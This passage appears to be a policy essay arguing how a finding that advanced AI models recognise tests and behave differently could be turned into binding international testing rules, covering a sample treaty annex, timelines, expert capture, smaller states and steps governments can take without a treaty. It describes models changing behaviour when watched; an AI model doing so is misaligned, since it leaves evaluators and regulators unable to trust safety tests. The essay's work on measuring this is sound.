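An agent that can complete a one-hour task when the Panel publishes its annual report could complete a 3.3-hour task by the next report at the slower growth rate, or an eight-hour task at the faster one. Morse and colleagues suggested an update every six months, which would reduce the growth between reports to a factor of 1.8 to 2.8.

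These are extrapolations, and the length of a task doesn't measure deception. The finding may also become more relevant as models improve. But the testing method goes out of date, because a test designed for agents that work for an hour may reveal little about agents that work for days.

At the end of this path, two years after OpenAI and Apollo published, the finding could at best enter a text that binds nobody.

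### The same finding with a testing annex

Suppose that on 1 July 2026 a treaty on AI testing had already been in force, with a technical committee that was allowed to make recommendations. The committee could have sent the member governments something like this:

> Some advanced models recognise tests and behave differently when they do. A good test result is therefore not enough to show that a model is safe. The Committee recommends, by 17 votes to 3, that the Conference add section 4 to the Testing Annex. By 29 September 2026 the Conference shall adopt this recommendation, reject it with written reasons, or return it with questions.

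The new section could read:

> 4.1 Each Party shall require developers to measure, for every version of a covered model, how often the model recognises a test and how its behaviour then changes.
>
> 4.2 Developers shall use at least two methods from the Committee's current list and let an independent evaluator repeat the measurement.
>
> 4.3 Developers shall report the results to the national authority before release and every six months afterwards. The authority shall send the full report to the Committee and publish a summary.
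>
> 4.4 No Party shall treat a test result as sufficient proof that a model is safe.

The treaty would set the timetable:

1. The committee sends its recommendation on 1 July 2026.
2. Governments reply within 90 days, by 29 September. If they can't reach consensus, they vote, and two-thirds is enough.
3. A state that disagrees has another 90 days, until 28 December, to opt out. It must then publish the method that it will require instead.
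4. The section binds all the other members 60 days later, on 26 February 2027.

The finding would become an obligation in 240 days, or about eight months. If governments sent the recommendation back once, and the committee and the governments then had 30 days each, it would become an obligation in late April instead. Under the present rules, the Compact review can't begin until more than 14 months after the Panel's report, and its result won't be binding.

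Eight months is still slow for AI, since agents' tasks would become 2.2 to 4 times as long in that time. The emergency change that Scher and colleagues propose would cover only the first month. The sample annex therefore puts the methods in a list that the committee can update without a vote, and keeps only the duty to measure in the text that governments adopt. Some governments would object that the list bypasses their consent, and they could reasonably ask for the power to remove a method from it.

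The wording covers every version of a model because a finding about one version may not hold for the next, as Kalkar and colleagues argue. Scholefield and colleagues report that the British AI institute has said evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe, and Section 4.4 follows that position.

The annex sets no pass mark because experts could not yet defend one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that the field has no consensus on what state-of-the-art risk modelling is, although the EU's code requires it. Section 4.1 also has a practical weakness, because a model may recognise a test without writing down that it has, and a developer could then honestly report a rate that is far too low. Using two methods reduces this risk but does not remove it.

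The comparison flatters the treaty, because it starts the clock when the treaty is already in force. Negotiating and ratifying one would take years.

### The leading states refuse UN authority

In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Other governments have also resisted international measures. On 25 November a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. The United States and the EU had both objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The same month, opposition from the United States and Russia weakened an agreement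 on autonomous weapons and left open whether future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

A UN treaty that let two-thirds of governments change the rules for American companies has almost no chance at present, and no clause can get around that. But the mechanisms don't depend on the UN. The United States and China have agreed on their own channel for AI incidents, and two governments can promise each other a reply within 90 days as easily as 190 can.

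An exit clause might reassure governments. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points to the START arms treaty, which ran for 15 years and let either side withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. AI may change much more in six months than missiles did, and a government that felt threatened might not wait out the notice period.

### Experts can be wrong or captured

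Experts on toxic chemicals once relied on mistaken assurances from the airline industry. AI experts depend more heavily on industry than they did, and their methods are less settled. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the UN Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties give any government that dislikes a finding an easy reason to dismiss it, although they don't show that the finding is wrong, and the Panel has been blunt about the failure of safeguards. Kalkar and colleagues see a similar danger in evaluators who work inside AI companies on those companies' terms.

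A duty to respond handles error better than letting experts impose rules alone, because governments can still refuse a mistaken recommendation. The sample recommendation lists three votes against, and the committee should also publish the dissenters' reasons. An annex could expire after two years unless governments renewed it, which would remove mistakes that no government wanted to keep. But a minority could then block the renewal of a good rule, so renewal should need fewer votes than adoption.

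None of this prevents capture. Public declarations of interests and funding from governments instead of donors would help more, but governments that pay can also apply pressure.

### Smaller states may be shut out

Many developing countries depend on AI that they cannot build, inspect or audit, according to UNRIC's *AI explained*. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* quotes the Panel's warning that countries using foreign models may lose "practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit". A stronger channel from safety findings to intergovernmental rules could make this worse. The council in the draft by Scher and colleagues would begin with two members, who would choose which other governments could take part in its debates. The World Internet Conference complains that developing countries already carry heavy compliance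 burdens but have hardly any influence over decisions.

The ozone treaty's double majority would work well for AI rules, since no annex could then pass by vote without the support of most developing countries. Smaller states could also use the reports without having any AI companies. Kenya, for instance, could bar its hospitals from buying a model whose developer had not filed the measurements in section 4, much as countries can turn away aircraft that fall below the minimum standards. It would need to pay a few people who can read such a report, but that would cost far less than building a model.

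### A stronger channel may drive out candid talk

People at the Internet Governance Forum say they speak freely because nobody is negotiating a text. If an engineer's remark could become a legal duty eight months later, her employer would send a lawyer with her, and she would speak less freely. The climate panel's experience supports this worry, since its most contested sentences are the ones that could affect a negotiation.

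This is a good reason to keep the forum and the channel separate. Only a written recommendation that the committee had voted on would start the 90 days, not anything said at an open meeting. The separation can't be complete, because many of the same people would take part in both.

Companies will report less about incidents if every report invites a fine. Under aviation's rules, accident investigators aim to prevent accidents, not assign blame, which helps people tell them the truth. Critics of the Panel's first brief would answer that OpenAI had failed to supervise its test, and that a blame-free system lets such a company go unpunished. Governments can partly address both concerns by protecting prompt and honest reports, punishing concealment, and leaving courts free to deal with the harm itself.

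### What governments can do without a treaty

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe three steps. The first is publication, which one company can do alone. The second is contracts that give an outsider the power to stop a system, and the third is law. They note that bank supervision began as an agreement among the banks. Governments could proceed in a similar order.

| Design choice | Possible now | What needs a treaty |
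|---|---|---|
| Reply by a deadline | Any government can publish one, and the General Assembly can invite them all to | A duty to reply, with a vote if governments miss the deadline |
| Testing annex | AI institutes can agree on methods, and national laws can require them | Binding changes for states that did not vote for them |
| Joint drafting | Governments can invite experts to draft a voluntary standard | A guaranteed seat for experts when the text is binding |
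| Urgent meeting | A group of governments can promise to meet when the Panel publishes a brief | A meeting that the country concerned cannot refuse |
| Access to companies | Contracts with evaluators, and national or EU law | Inspection across borders |
| Confidential version | Agreements between governments that trust one another | Equal access for rivals and for small states |

Agreed test methods are probably the best place to start. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists evaluations of whole systems, assessments of loss-of-control risk and secure testing facilities among its priorities. If the network of AI institutes agreed on a way to measure whether models recognize tests, the EU's AI Office could expect companies that signed its code to take it into account. A voluntary method would then have legal weight in a large market without a new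 treaty or law.

Domestic laws are moving in the same direction, though unevenly. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues report that California set up a system in September 2026 to approve independent evaluators but does not require any company to use one. A bill in the US Congress would require an assessment every six months. If American law made these audits public, other governments could read the results without the United States having to accept any international authority.

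A club of willing states could go further by promising to respond to expert findings, share incident reports and buy only models that had undergone the agreed tests. It could start with the members of the AI institutes' network. Without China, its rules would not cover many of the leading open-weight models, and the Chinese government might see them as another trade barrier. The club could reduce that suspicion by letting any developer take the tests and by publishing the test methods but not the questions.

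Some preparation is useful even if no treaty follows. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, argues that research and government policy today can reduce both the cost of checking a later agreement and the security concerns about it. The seismologists did similar preparatory work for the test ban.

Asking governments to publish replies to the Panel's findings would take the least effort. The second UN AI Dialogue ends on 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs could invite every government to respond in writing to the Panel's new report within 90 days, by 2 August. The replies would then be public before September, when the General Assembly opens the session that reviews the Global Digital Compact. The United States might not reply, and many other governments might send only a paragraph of thanks. But negotiators would know which governments accepted the finding that models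 recognise when they are being tested and which disputed it, which they cannot learn from the New Delhi Declaration.
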